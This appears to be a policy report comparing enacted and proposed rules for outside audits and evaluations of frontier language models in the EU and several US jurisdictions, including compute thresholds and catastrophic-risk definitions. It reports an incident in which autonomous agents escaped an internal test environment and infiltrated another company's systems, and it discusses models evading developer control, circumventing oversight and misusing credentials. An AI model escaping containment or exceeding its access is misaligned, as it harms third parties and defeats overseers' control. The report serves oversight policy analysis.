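# External scrutiny requirements for frontier language models: enacted and proposed rules

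## What external scrutiny is and which rules now exist

External scrutiny is the examination of an AI company or its models by people who do not work for the company. The examiners may come from a government agency, a private firm, a nonprofit or a university. The European Union and several US states have passed laws relevant to external scrutiny of the developers of the most capable language models, and more bills are pending.

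A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to produce new text. Current models also write software and, given access to tools, carry out long tasks on a computer. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time. The US state laws define them by the amount of computation used in training (more than 10^26 arithmetic operations), which a company can estimate before anyone has tested the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) instead define them by performance, as models no more than a year behind the best general-purpose systems, because they consider capability more closely tied to risk.

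### Why a developer's word is hard to check

Developers train a language model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they have to find out what it can do, mostly by trying it. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) points out that the range of possible behaviours is vast, and that users have often discovered abilities only after release, through clever prompting or by connecting a model to other software. Even an honest developer will therefore miss things, and a less honest one may prefer not to look or not to disclose what it finds. The paper draws a comparison with the tobacco companies, which for about fifty years concealed their data on the harm their products did.

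Publishing more information helps only up to a point. Brundage and colleagues observe that public documents rarely give a test's precise conditions, so readers cannot tell whether the result applies to ordinary use or whether the company softened the bad findings. Some of the secrecy is legitimate, since a detailed account of how a model might help someone build a weapon is itself dangerous. Outsiders who test the public product also learn little about a model that the company has so far used only internally.

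In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous agents broke out of an internal testing environment and infiltrated the systems of Hugging Face, a machine learning platform. In StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), Ben Snyder of the advocacy group Encode AI complained that the outside researchers who investigated had limited access to company information and only a few days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of computing credits on its investigation, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

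It is unclear whether California's law required OpenAI to report the incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a page presenting a bill to strengthen that law, makes this complaint. Bauer-Kahan and Snyder are both campaigning for new legislation, so they have reason to make the gap look wide. Whatever the merits of their proposals, an inquiry is a weak check if it depends on the goodwill of the company being investigated.

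There is also evidence that outsiders find safety problems when a company gives them access. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and identified safety problems that the developers then fixed.

### The frontier AI framework

Most of the US state rules depend on a document called a frontier AI framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of mass casualties or of more than a billion dollars in damage. The framework is the company's safety plan. It describes what abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company tests for them, what safeguards it adds when it finds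 them, and how it reviews those safeguards before release. It also describes how the company protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

The company writes this plan itself. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains why California chose this approach. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in the wrong practices, but waiting too long may leave people exposed. California therefore trusts the companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. It also gives government bodies the means to verify what the companies disclose. New York took its framework requirements from California, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

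Because the developer writes its own plan, an outsider can check whether the company followed it without learning whether the plan was any good.

### Audit, assessment and evaluation

Suppose a company's framework commits it to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to install a filter against requests for such help if the model scores above a set threshold.

An **audit** checks whether the company did what a law or its own plan requires. The auditor asks for the test records, compares their dates with the release date and looks for proof that any required filter was running. The company can pass even if it set a threshold so high that no model would ever reach it.

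An **assessment** is a judgement of whether the safeguards are good enough. The examiner asks whether the mark is in a sensible place and whether the filter would stop a determined person. One example is METR's review of a report by Anthropic, another leading developer, on the risk of sabotage by its models.

An **evaluation** is a test of the model itself. For example, biologists try to get dangerous instructions out of it, with and without the filter. The results show only what the model did under those conditions, not what the company will do about it. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

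Testing, auditing and assessment inform one another. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research writing on the forum LessWrong, separates generating facts from analysing evidence, and doubts that the same organisation should do both, since the skills seem very different. Testing a model generates facts, while auditors and assessors mostly analyse evidence. Buck expects outsiders to produce only a small share of the facts that matter and the company to report the rest. If that is right, much assessment will rely on material the assessor did not produce.

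The field uses "audit" and "assessment" loosely, and Buck criticizes *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, for conflating the two activities. The paper does use "audit" for an exercise that both verifies a company's claims and measures its practices against outside standards, which includes much of what this report calls assessment. It uses "assessment" as the umbrella term. News coverage is no stricter. StateScoop describes a New York bill as requiring "independent audits", but the bill's examiners would evaluate safety practices and risk assessments, so this report would call them assessors.

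Legislators have sometimes distinguished compliance from safety. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813, a bill on independent examiners, described two kinds of standards. "Minimum compliance standards" concern whether a system meets the state's legal requirements, and "advanced safety standards" concern whether it goes substantially beyond them and reflects emerging best practice. In any of these rules, the question the examiner has to answer matters more than what the text calls the exercise.

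### Where the idea came from

Outside audits are routine in finance, and the AI proposals draw on both their methods and their failures. Anderljung and colleagues (2023) cite Enron, the energy company whose auditors failed to uncover and report its fraud, as an example of failed scrutiny. They blame the auditors' dependence on Enron's management, incentives not to criticise it, formulaic standards, and a lack of expertise and resources in the committee overseeing the auditor. They argue that badly designed scrutiny can be worse than useless because it creates a false sense of security. They propose six requirements under the acronym ASPIRE: access, searching attitude, proportionality, independence, resources and expertise.

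Examiners need more access than the public product provides. They need background information about the model, the ability to train it further to see what it could then do, and the version that existed before the developer added safeguards. Each additional person with access makes a leak or theft more likely, so the paper suggests controlled interfaces that let outsiders work on a model without holding a copy.

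The paper defines a searching attitude as a willingness to go beyond standard tests. A company can tune a product to a known test, as Volkswagen did when it built cars that met emissions limits only during regulators' tests. Examiners should try to "break" a model, by provoking bad behaviour, and to "stretch" it, by drawing out the most it can do. The paper suggests that examiners may be better understood as scientists than as auditors, a view that fits poorly with laws built around compliance checks.

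Proportionality means that scrutiny rises with the risk, much as a new aircraft design faces a longer certification than a change to an old one. Independence requires the developer to give up some control over who does the work, how they are paid, what they may ask, what they may see, and who receives the results. A developer that controls only access can still effectively block the work.

Resources are chiefly time, money and computing power. OpenAI's GPT-4 had six months of evaluation before its release in 2023, and Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least that much outside scrutiny for frontier models. Snyder described a much shorter period, a few days, in the Hugging Face case, though that was for an incident inquiry rather than a pre-release evaluation. No single team has all the necessary expertise, and in some fields, such as countering biological weapons, perhaps only a few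 government bodies have it.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which has more than forty authors, followed in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues extend scrutiny from the model to the whole company, including its information security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They argue that a sound test of one model can mislead anyone who treats it as an assessment of the company. They grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust, and they want findings to expire once the underlying facts change, which can happen within days for an AI system. They also concede that auditors need meaningful standards to audit against. Several of the authors work at organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so the paper is partly a proposal from prospective auditors.

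### The rules in December 2026

No US state law yet in effect requires developers to undergo an outside audit. The oldest state law, *California SB 53* (2025), is mainly about disclosure. In its findings, the California Legislature said it intended "to create more transparency". The table gives the legal status of each rule as of early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Rule | Status | Date of effect | Kind of scrutiny |
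|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | Evaluation |
| European Union | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | Publication in July 2025 | Evaluation |
| California | SB 53 | In force | 1 January 2026 | Disclosure of outside evaluation |
| California | SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law since September 2026 | Certification under SB 813 due by January 2028 | Standards and a registry for examiners |
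| California | ASSURE Act (AB 1) | Proposal of 7 December 2026 | None yet | Continuing assessment by evaluators inside the company |
| New York | RAISE Act, as amended | Law, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure of outside evaluation |
| New York | RAISE Act 2.0 (S10731) | Proposal of late October 2026 | None yet | Assessment by state-licensed examiners |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Law, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Audit |
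| Virginia | HB 797 | Law that orders a study | Possible bill in early 2027 | Licensing of auditors, under study |
| US Congress | FRONTIER Act | Proposal | None yet | Evaluation |
| US Congress | MONITOR Act | Proposal | None yet | Evaluation, with approval before release |
| US Congress | SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | None yet | Evaluation by government staff inside companies |
| United States | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitments of 29 September 2026 | Outside auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Audit |

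AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three main state laws as sharing a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also required an annual outside audit. The governor signed the act that December after negotiating changes, and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley reports that the amended law no longer includes the audit requirement.

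Illinois enacted its AI safety law in July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, count it as the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require an independent audit. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*). New York may go further. RAISE Act 2.0 would introduce licensed examiners, and the state's research centre is to test models itself (Shanklin, 2026, *New York will independently test AI models*).

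California's two September laws chiefly regulate the people and organisations that examine AI systems, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests a duty on developers. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 covers how independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI systems, can assess compliance with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. Only those on the registry may offer or conduct an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives 9 September as the bill's approval date.

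The ASSURE Act, which would amend SB 53, appeared on the same day as several other California bills. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary written the next day, lists SB 27 and SB 11 among them. SB 27 would cap the share of computing power that companies devote to AI research, and SB 11 is an outright moratorium. Both are left out of the table because they would restrict development itself.

No federal rule on external scrutiny is binding yet. None of the three congressional proposals was law on 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by Transformer, an AI policy news outlet. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed under the Accord to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

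## Which developers and models are covered

Whether these rules cover a company depends on how much computation it used to train a model and, in the US, on how large the company is. The US rules exempt a company of any size if it has never trained a model above the computation threshold. A company that has trained one must make some basic disclosures, but heavier duties, such as the annual audit in Illinois, apply only if it also meets the size test. The European Union has no size test.

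| Rule | Training compute | Company size for the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations (a presumption) | None |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the preceding year |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the preceding year |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the preceding year |
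| FRONTIER Act (July 2026), "large" | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026), "very large" | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months |

### Training compute

The Illinois General Assembly defined a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is trained on broad data, serves general purposes and adapts to many tasks, so an enormous weather-forecasting model would probably not count. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A model whose original training run used 8 × 10^25 operations would therefore exceed the threshold if its developer spent another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The definition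 also covers anyone who "initiates the training" of such a model, so the law can apply to a developer before the model is finished.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has nearly the same definition. The July text misprints the threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations and would cover every existing general-purpose model. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), gives the intended figure of 10^26. The bill has been with the House Energy and Commerce Committee since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

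The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of the 10^26 threshold in some other rules. The developer may argue that its model lacks the capabilities that create this risk, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Few developers publish their training compute, but anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate it:

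compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. When the model reads a token, it performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, so only the parameters in that part, called "active" parameters, count.

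At roughly six operations per active parameter per token, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens would reach the US threshold of 10^26 operations with about 420 billion active parameters (10^26 ÷ (6 × 40 trillion)). It would reach the European threshold of 10^25 with about 42 billion.

Published figures for two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) show how they compare with the thresholds. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European threshold but below the American one. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model later that year with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is below both thresholds, and about one-thirtieth of the American one.

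The formula omits the extra computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text. It also undercounts reinforcement learning, in which a model may generate many attempts at a problem and learn from only a few. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, whether or not the developer keeps it. The Illinois Act counts computing for reinforcement learning, which on a natural reading includes the discarded attempts, but it has no detailed counting rules. It also does not specify whether to count calculations that some training set-ups repeat to save memory.

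A developer can check its training compute figure against its hardware records. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity, 100,000 chips need about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. An outsider usually has neither the hardware records nor the token count, so in practice it is the developer who says whether its model is over the threshold.

The US total may leave out other computing that affects a model's abilities. The Illinois definition does not mention smaller trial runs, the generation of artificial training text, or the training of a larger model whose answers a smaller one learns to imitate. This imitation, called distillation, can give a small model abilities that would take far more computation to produce from scratch. The European Act's explanatory recitals do include generating artificial data in the total.

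### Company size

Illinois classifies a developer as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. A laboratory with no sales is large if a company with more than $500 million in revenue controls it. The total excludes the revenue of minority investors that don't control the developer, even if they have invested billions.

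The July FRONTIER Act would instead have measured a developer's size over the previous 36 months, recalculated on the first day of each month, and would have required both revenue and spending on AI. Spending included money for developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company classified it in its accounts, so a developer could not reduce the figure by booking a data centre as a long-term asset.

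The revenue figures cover three years, so $50 million amounts to less than $17 million a year and $5 billion to about $1.7 billion a year. A developer that earns $300 million every year and has spent $2 billion on AI over three years would be large under the July bill but not in Illinois. The monthly recalculation can also cover a fast-growing company sooner. In Illinois, a developer whose sales first pass $500 million in February 2027 does not become large until January 2028.

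The July bill's definition of an affiliate mentions control only "through an intermediary", which may be another drafting slip. Read literally, the definition could exclude a parent company that owns a laboratory directly, the usual arrangement.

These numbers may not apply to the bills of late 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts but gives no compute or size threshold for any of them. The SAFE AI sponsors also gave no threshold when they announced their outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), though Jacobs promised a law "built to adapt as the technology changes". California's ASSURE Act would amend SB 53, so it would cover the same developers and models unless it also changes that law's definitions. *California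 Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the bill's targets only as the companies building the most advanced models.

### Three invented developers

Suppose a company earns $40 billion a year, has spent $20 billion on AI in three years, and used 3 × 10^25 operations to train its largest model. It is not a frontier developer in Illinois, so its revenue is not considered. It is not one under the July FRONTIER Act either. Training several such models would not change this, because both definitions count the computing used for each model separately. The company would be covered under both if it used more than 7 × 10^25 further operations to train the same model. In the European Union, the model has already used three times the threshold, and the company would have to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.

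Illinois treats a start-up that has spent $4 billion in three years, earned $10 million, and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations as a frontier developer, but not a large one. The start-up has to report critical safety incidents, and it has to publish a basic description of a model only when it makes the model available to others. It does not need a safety framework or an audit.

Federal drafters noticed this kind of company but dealt with only part of the problem. The Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft of June 2026, covered only frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, whereas the state laws use a revenue test only to identify large developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. The start-up would therefore have had no duties under the draft. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post, calls this the "Ilya loophole",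 presumably after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions before it had a product. The post credits the July bill with fixing it, because the basic duties now apply to any developer that crosses the compute threshold.

That is true of transparency and incident reporting. But the bill counted a company as a large developer only if it met both the revenue and the spending test. The start-up would meet the spending test. Even if it spent $40 billion instead of $4 billion, though, the framework and audit requirements would not apply until its revenue over 36 months passed $50 million.

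Whether Illinois covers **a firm that modifies someone else's open-weight model** is unclear. Suppose a firm downloads a model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and trains it further with 10^24 of its own. The Act adds the original training run to any modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which suggests that the modified model counts as a frontier model. But the Act defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold, and this firm may not qualify because it used only 0.5% as much computing power as the original developer.

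An earlier draft was more explicit about modified models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 19 May, contained two sentences that are not in the Act. Under the first, the original developer would no longer be the frontier developer when an unaffiliated person created a modified or derivative version of its model. Under the second, that person would be a frontier developer if they met the definition's requirements "with respect to that modified or derivative version".

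Those sentences would have separated the original developer's obligations from what others do with its weights. Whether someone who modifies a model meets the requirements would still have depended on whose computing goes into the total. Without those sentences, the original developer can still argue that its framework has to cover only its own models, and that someone else's modified version is not one of them. But the Act defines deployment to include making a model available for "modification" and "copying", and it defines catastrophic risk to include the risk from deployment. A company therefore has good reason to consider what others could turn its model into before it releases the weights.

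The July FRONTIER Act listed the original developer's release of a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", meaning a change in how a model is deployed that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. It did not separately address people who modify the weights afterwards. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier generally becomes responsible for a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The invented firm uses far less than that.

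The dispute in Illinois matters less to a small firm, which would owe only the basic duties if its revenue is below $500 million, than to a large software company that builds its products on a downloaded model. A company that runs such a model without further training is not a frontier developer, because it has trained nothing.

### Companies probably covered in late 2026

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts "roughly five frontier labs", and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that the top tier of the July bill would cover "roughly five companies". Neither figure is a legal finding. The five are most likely OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta.

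OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have revenue far above $500 million and sell models that are among the most capable in the world, so they have very likely trained models using more than 10^26 operations. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names all three, along with xAI, as companies that the June draft would have required to be audited twice a year. This is a news outlet's reading of a draft and doesn't show how much compute any company used. SpaceX owns xAI, so SpaceX's revenue counts towards xAI's size under the affiliate rule.

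Meta is not on the Tech Times list, but it easily passes every size test. In 2024 it was already within a factor of three of the compute line, so a single larger training run since then would have been enough to cross it. Meta also joined the White House Accord on outside auditors, as did SpaceX and Nvidia, but this is weaker evidence because joining the voluntary agreement does not require a model above 10^26. Amazon and Microsoft are plainly big enough for any of the size tests. It is unclear whether Nvidia, Amazon or Microsoft has developed a model of its own that crosses the compute line. Selling or hosting another developer's model does not count.

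The Illinois definitions do not exempt foreign companies or open-weight models. The Act covers large developers that build, release or run a frontier model even partly within Illinois, and a Chinese company that offers its weights to users in Illinois arguably deploys the model there. Alibaba, which publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, would easily pass the revenue test and would be covered once it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's 2024 compute figure suggests that it is not covered, although a newer model could be much bigger. Based on training compute, the five American developers are probably covered, and the Chinese developers may be.

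From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which must publish a list of those that have filed. The list should provide better evidence of which developers are covered, but it will omit companies that wrongly believe they are under the threshold and companies that ignore the law.

### Whether compute is a good measure

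The case for a compute threshold is mostly practical. A company can work out how much compute a training run will use while planning it, and the figure does not depend on how well anyone tests the finished model. The threshold also spares small developers, since very few can afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

Critics object that training compute only loosely predicts what a model can do. The most serious version of this objection is that training becomes more efficient over time. Epoch AI estimated that, from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, abilities that take 10^26 operations at the start of 2027 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. A developer could then build a model as dangerous as the ones that led to the law while staying well below its threshold. A fixed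 threshold can also cover too many models, as hardware gets cheaper and more companies train large models that are far less capable than the leading ones.

Another weakness is that the count excludes compute used after training. A model that spends longer reasoning before it answers, or that works with hundreds of copies of itself, may accomplish much more than it did in its developer's first tests, even though its training compute hasn't changed.

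Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act is a bill on government access to frontier models. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, it defines these models by capability rather than by a fixed amount of compute, and it covers systems that combine several models. Brundage and colleagues also prefer a capability test.

Capability definitions are circular, because someone has to test a model thoroughly before anyone knows whether the law requires thorough tests. They also give a developer that would rather not be covered an incentive to test less thoroughly. A definition tied to the best current systems, such as the one in *Frontier AI Auditing*, is also hard to apply because a company may not know how capable its rivals' unreleased models are.

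Compute is a tolerable first filter if regulators can also designate dangerous models below the threshold. The European Union has this power, but the Illinois Act doesn't provide it, and the July FRONTIER Act's definitions didn't either. Adding it would give regulators more discretion and companies less certainty, but the efficiency figures suggest that a compute threshold will become outdated if nobody can override it.

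### Who may change the thresholds

Only the legislature can change the coverage threshold in Illinois. The state's emergency management agency may recommend updates in a yearly report, with the first due by January 2029. California's Department of Technology has a similar advisory role under SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists which companies to cover among the decisions California still has to make in carrying out the law. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure itself through secondary legislation.

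The July FRONTIER Act would have let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official would have reviewed the compute, revenue and spending figures at least every two years, aiming to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. The factors to consider included advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency".

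Those instructions fit badly with a power only to raise the threshold. Inflation and cheaper hardware are reasons to raise it, but more efficient training methods are often a reason to lower it, because they bring the same dangerous abilities within reach of smaller training runs. An Under Secretary who concluded that the threshold had become too high would have had to ask Congress for a new law. A reasonable argument for the restriction is that an agency should not be able to extend its own reach to companies that Congress left out, and the sponsors' summary calls the rulemaking authority "narrow". But any change made without a new law would have left fewer models under scrutiny.

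## Which risks are covered

The US laws focus outside scrutiny on sudden, very large-scale harm. Under them, a developer's safety framework has to address only catastrophic risks, so an auditor who checks compliance with it has little reason to look at anything else. The European Union's rules cover a wider and vaguer range of harms, while China's reviews focus on the content a model produces.

### Catastrophic risk in the US laws

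California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk, in almost identical words, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to large-scale harm in a single incident. The wording comes from SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, repeats it, and the Illinois General Assembly also adopted it.

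The threshold is reached if the model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause property losses above $1 billion. Property can be intangible, so stolen bank deposits or destroyed data probably count. A fall in share value does not count in Illinois. The Act does not define "serious injury", and it is unclear whether sales that businesses lose during a long power cut count as property losses.

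All of this harm must come from one incident, a term the laws do not define. A model that contributes to one death a day for a year would exceed the harm threshold, but probably not in a single incident. Cooley reports that the 2026 amendment added the single-incident requirement to New York's law.

The model does not have to be the only or main cause of the harm. If a terrorist group already has a laboratory and a trained chemist, and a model solves the one problem holding them up, the model has arguably made a material contribution. The definition also lists the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, so it includes the risk that poorly secured weights will be stolen and the risk from models the developer uses only internally. The definition sets no probability threshold for "foreseeable" or "material", so the developer is the first to judge whether a one-in-a-thousand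 chance of disaster is large enough to plan for.

Finally, the incident must involve a model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

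This list has gaps. The definition appears to exclude an attack on a hospital network by a criminal gang that uses a model but directs every step itself. The weapons clause does not mention cyberattacks, the crime clause requires an absence of meaningful human oversight, and the model has not evaded anyone's control. Yet the California Legislature's findings name AI-enabled hacking among the dangers of advanced AI. The definition also appears to exclude helping a person build a conventional bomb.

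Plain malfunctions may also not be covered. If an agent running a chemical plant causes an explosion by mistake, it has not evaded control, and the explosion is hard to call murder because murder generally requires intent.

### Exclusions

The state laws and the July FRONTIER Act have the same three exclusions. One is for information that the public can already get in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore defend a model's answer by pointing to a textbook, but not to a rival's chatbot. The exclusion applies to information, and a model can give other kinds of help. For example, a model might work out from a photograph why a user's culture failed, which a reader of a public microbiology manual would have to do alone. A developer whose model can do that would struggle to rely on the exclusion.

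The laws also exempt lawful activity of the federal government, which presumably includes most American military and intelligence uses. The exemption does not extend to state or foreign governments.

The last exclusion is for harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This adds little because the definition already requires a material contribution. It may reassure a developer whose model runs inside a larger product that fails for other reasons.

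### The July FRONTIER wording

The July 2026 U.S. House bill adds cyber weapons to the weapons clause, which would close much of the gap for hacking under human direction, although the bill does not define a cyber weapon. It also replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". An examiner in Illinois has to judge how skilled the help is, whereas an examiner under the bill would ask whether people could already get it. Help with a simple but secret step in making a weapon would therefore count under the bill but perhaps not in Illinois.

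The new phrase is awkward because once a company releases a model to everyone, the model's help is publicly available in the ordinary sense. The exclusion for public information avoids this problem by ruling out foundation models as a source, but the weapons clause has no such limit. The sponsors presumably did not intend a model's release to take it outside the definition, and a court would probably read the two passages together. The sponsors have since revised the bill, so this wording may not survive.

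### Systemic risk in the European Union

The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page listing the AI Act's definitions, describes systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services that other companies build on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of casualties or financial loss and does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so slow and scattered harms can qualify.

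The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- **Harmful manipulation:** strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

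The Code's description of cyber offence includes helping human attackers, which the state laws seem not to cover. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, which has no counterpart in the US definition.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories must also look for other systemic risks. A developer first lists candidate risks. The Code's examples include public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The developer then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic risks of its model.

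Any other risk that the developer identifies gets much the same analysis as the four named risks, including model evaluations and an estimate of probability and severity, but the rules for deciding whether it is acceptable are looser. The developer must define measurable levels of capability for each named risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, but may use different criteria for other risks if such levels are unsuitable.

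Which risks are covered therefore depends largely on what the developer chooses to identify. A developer could leave out bias, for example, by arguing that it is not specific to the most advanced models, since weaker models are biased too. In a statement accompanying the chapter, the experts who chaired the drafting urged the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

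### Internal use

A model can do harm during internal testing, as in the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies autonomous AI research as one of the most consequential uses of a developer's internal models. A flawed model that helps build its successors could pass on the flaw before any release prompts an outside check.

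The US state laws require a large developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer set the alternative schedule and notify the state, while New York must agree to it. Illinois does not require a framework until 2028, but its Act does not similarly delay the summaries.

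The public learns little about models that a company uses only internally, because the company does not have to publish transparency reports for them and the internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

The July FRONTIER Act would cover more. It would require a developer's framework to address the decision to use a model internally, however limited the use. The licensed examiners assessing the largest developers would have to consider internal use as well as release.

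The European Union's position is less clear. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. An explanatory recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also exempts some models that a company uses for purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise does not extend the internal-use exemption to these models.

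It is unclear whether the rules cover a very capable model that a company uses only for its own AI research, because the research exception seems to exempt it while the recital seems to cover it. The Code partly fills this gap for signatories, who agree to run lighter tests throughout development and to keep developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. However, they do not have to complete the full assessment until shortly before the model goes on the market.

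### Four test cases

The table applies the definitions to four invented cases.

| Case | Illinois | July FRONTIER Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model helps an amateur with a pathogen | Covered if the help is expert-level | Covered if the help is not publicly available | Covered as a named risk |
| Agent commits many small frauds totalling over $1 billion | Covered only if they are a single incident | Covered only if they are a single incident | Probably covered |
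| Chatbot harms a teenager | Not covered | Not covered | Serious harm must be reported; prior assessment uncertain |
| Model misuses credentials, with no injury | Reportable only in some cases of deception | Reportable if it is a "loss of control" | Reportable if it is a serious security breach |

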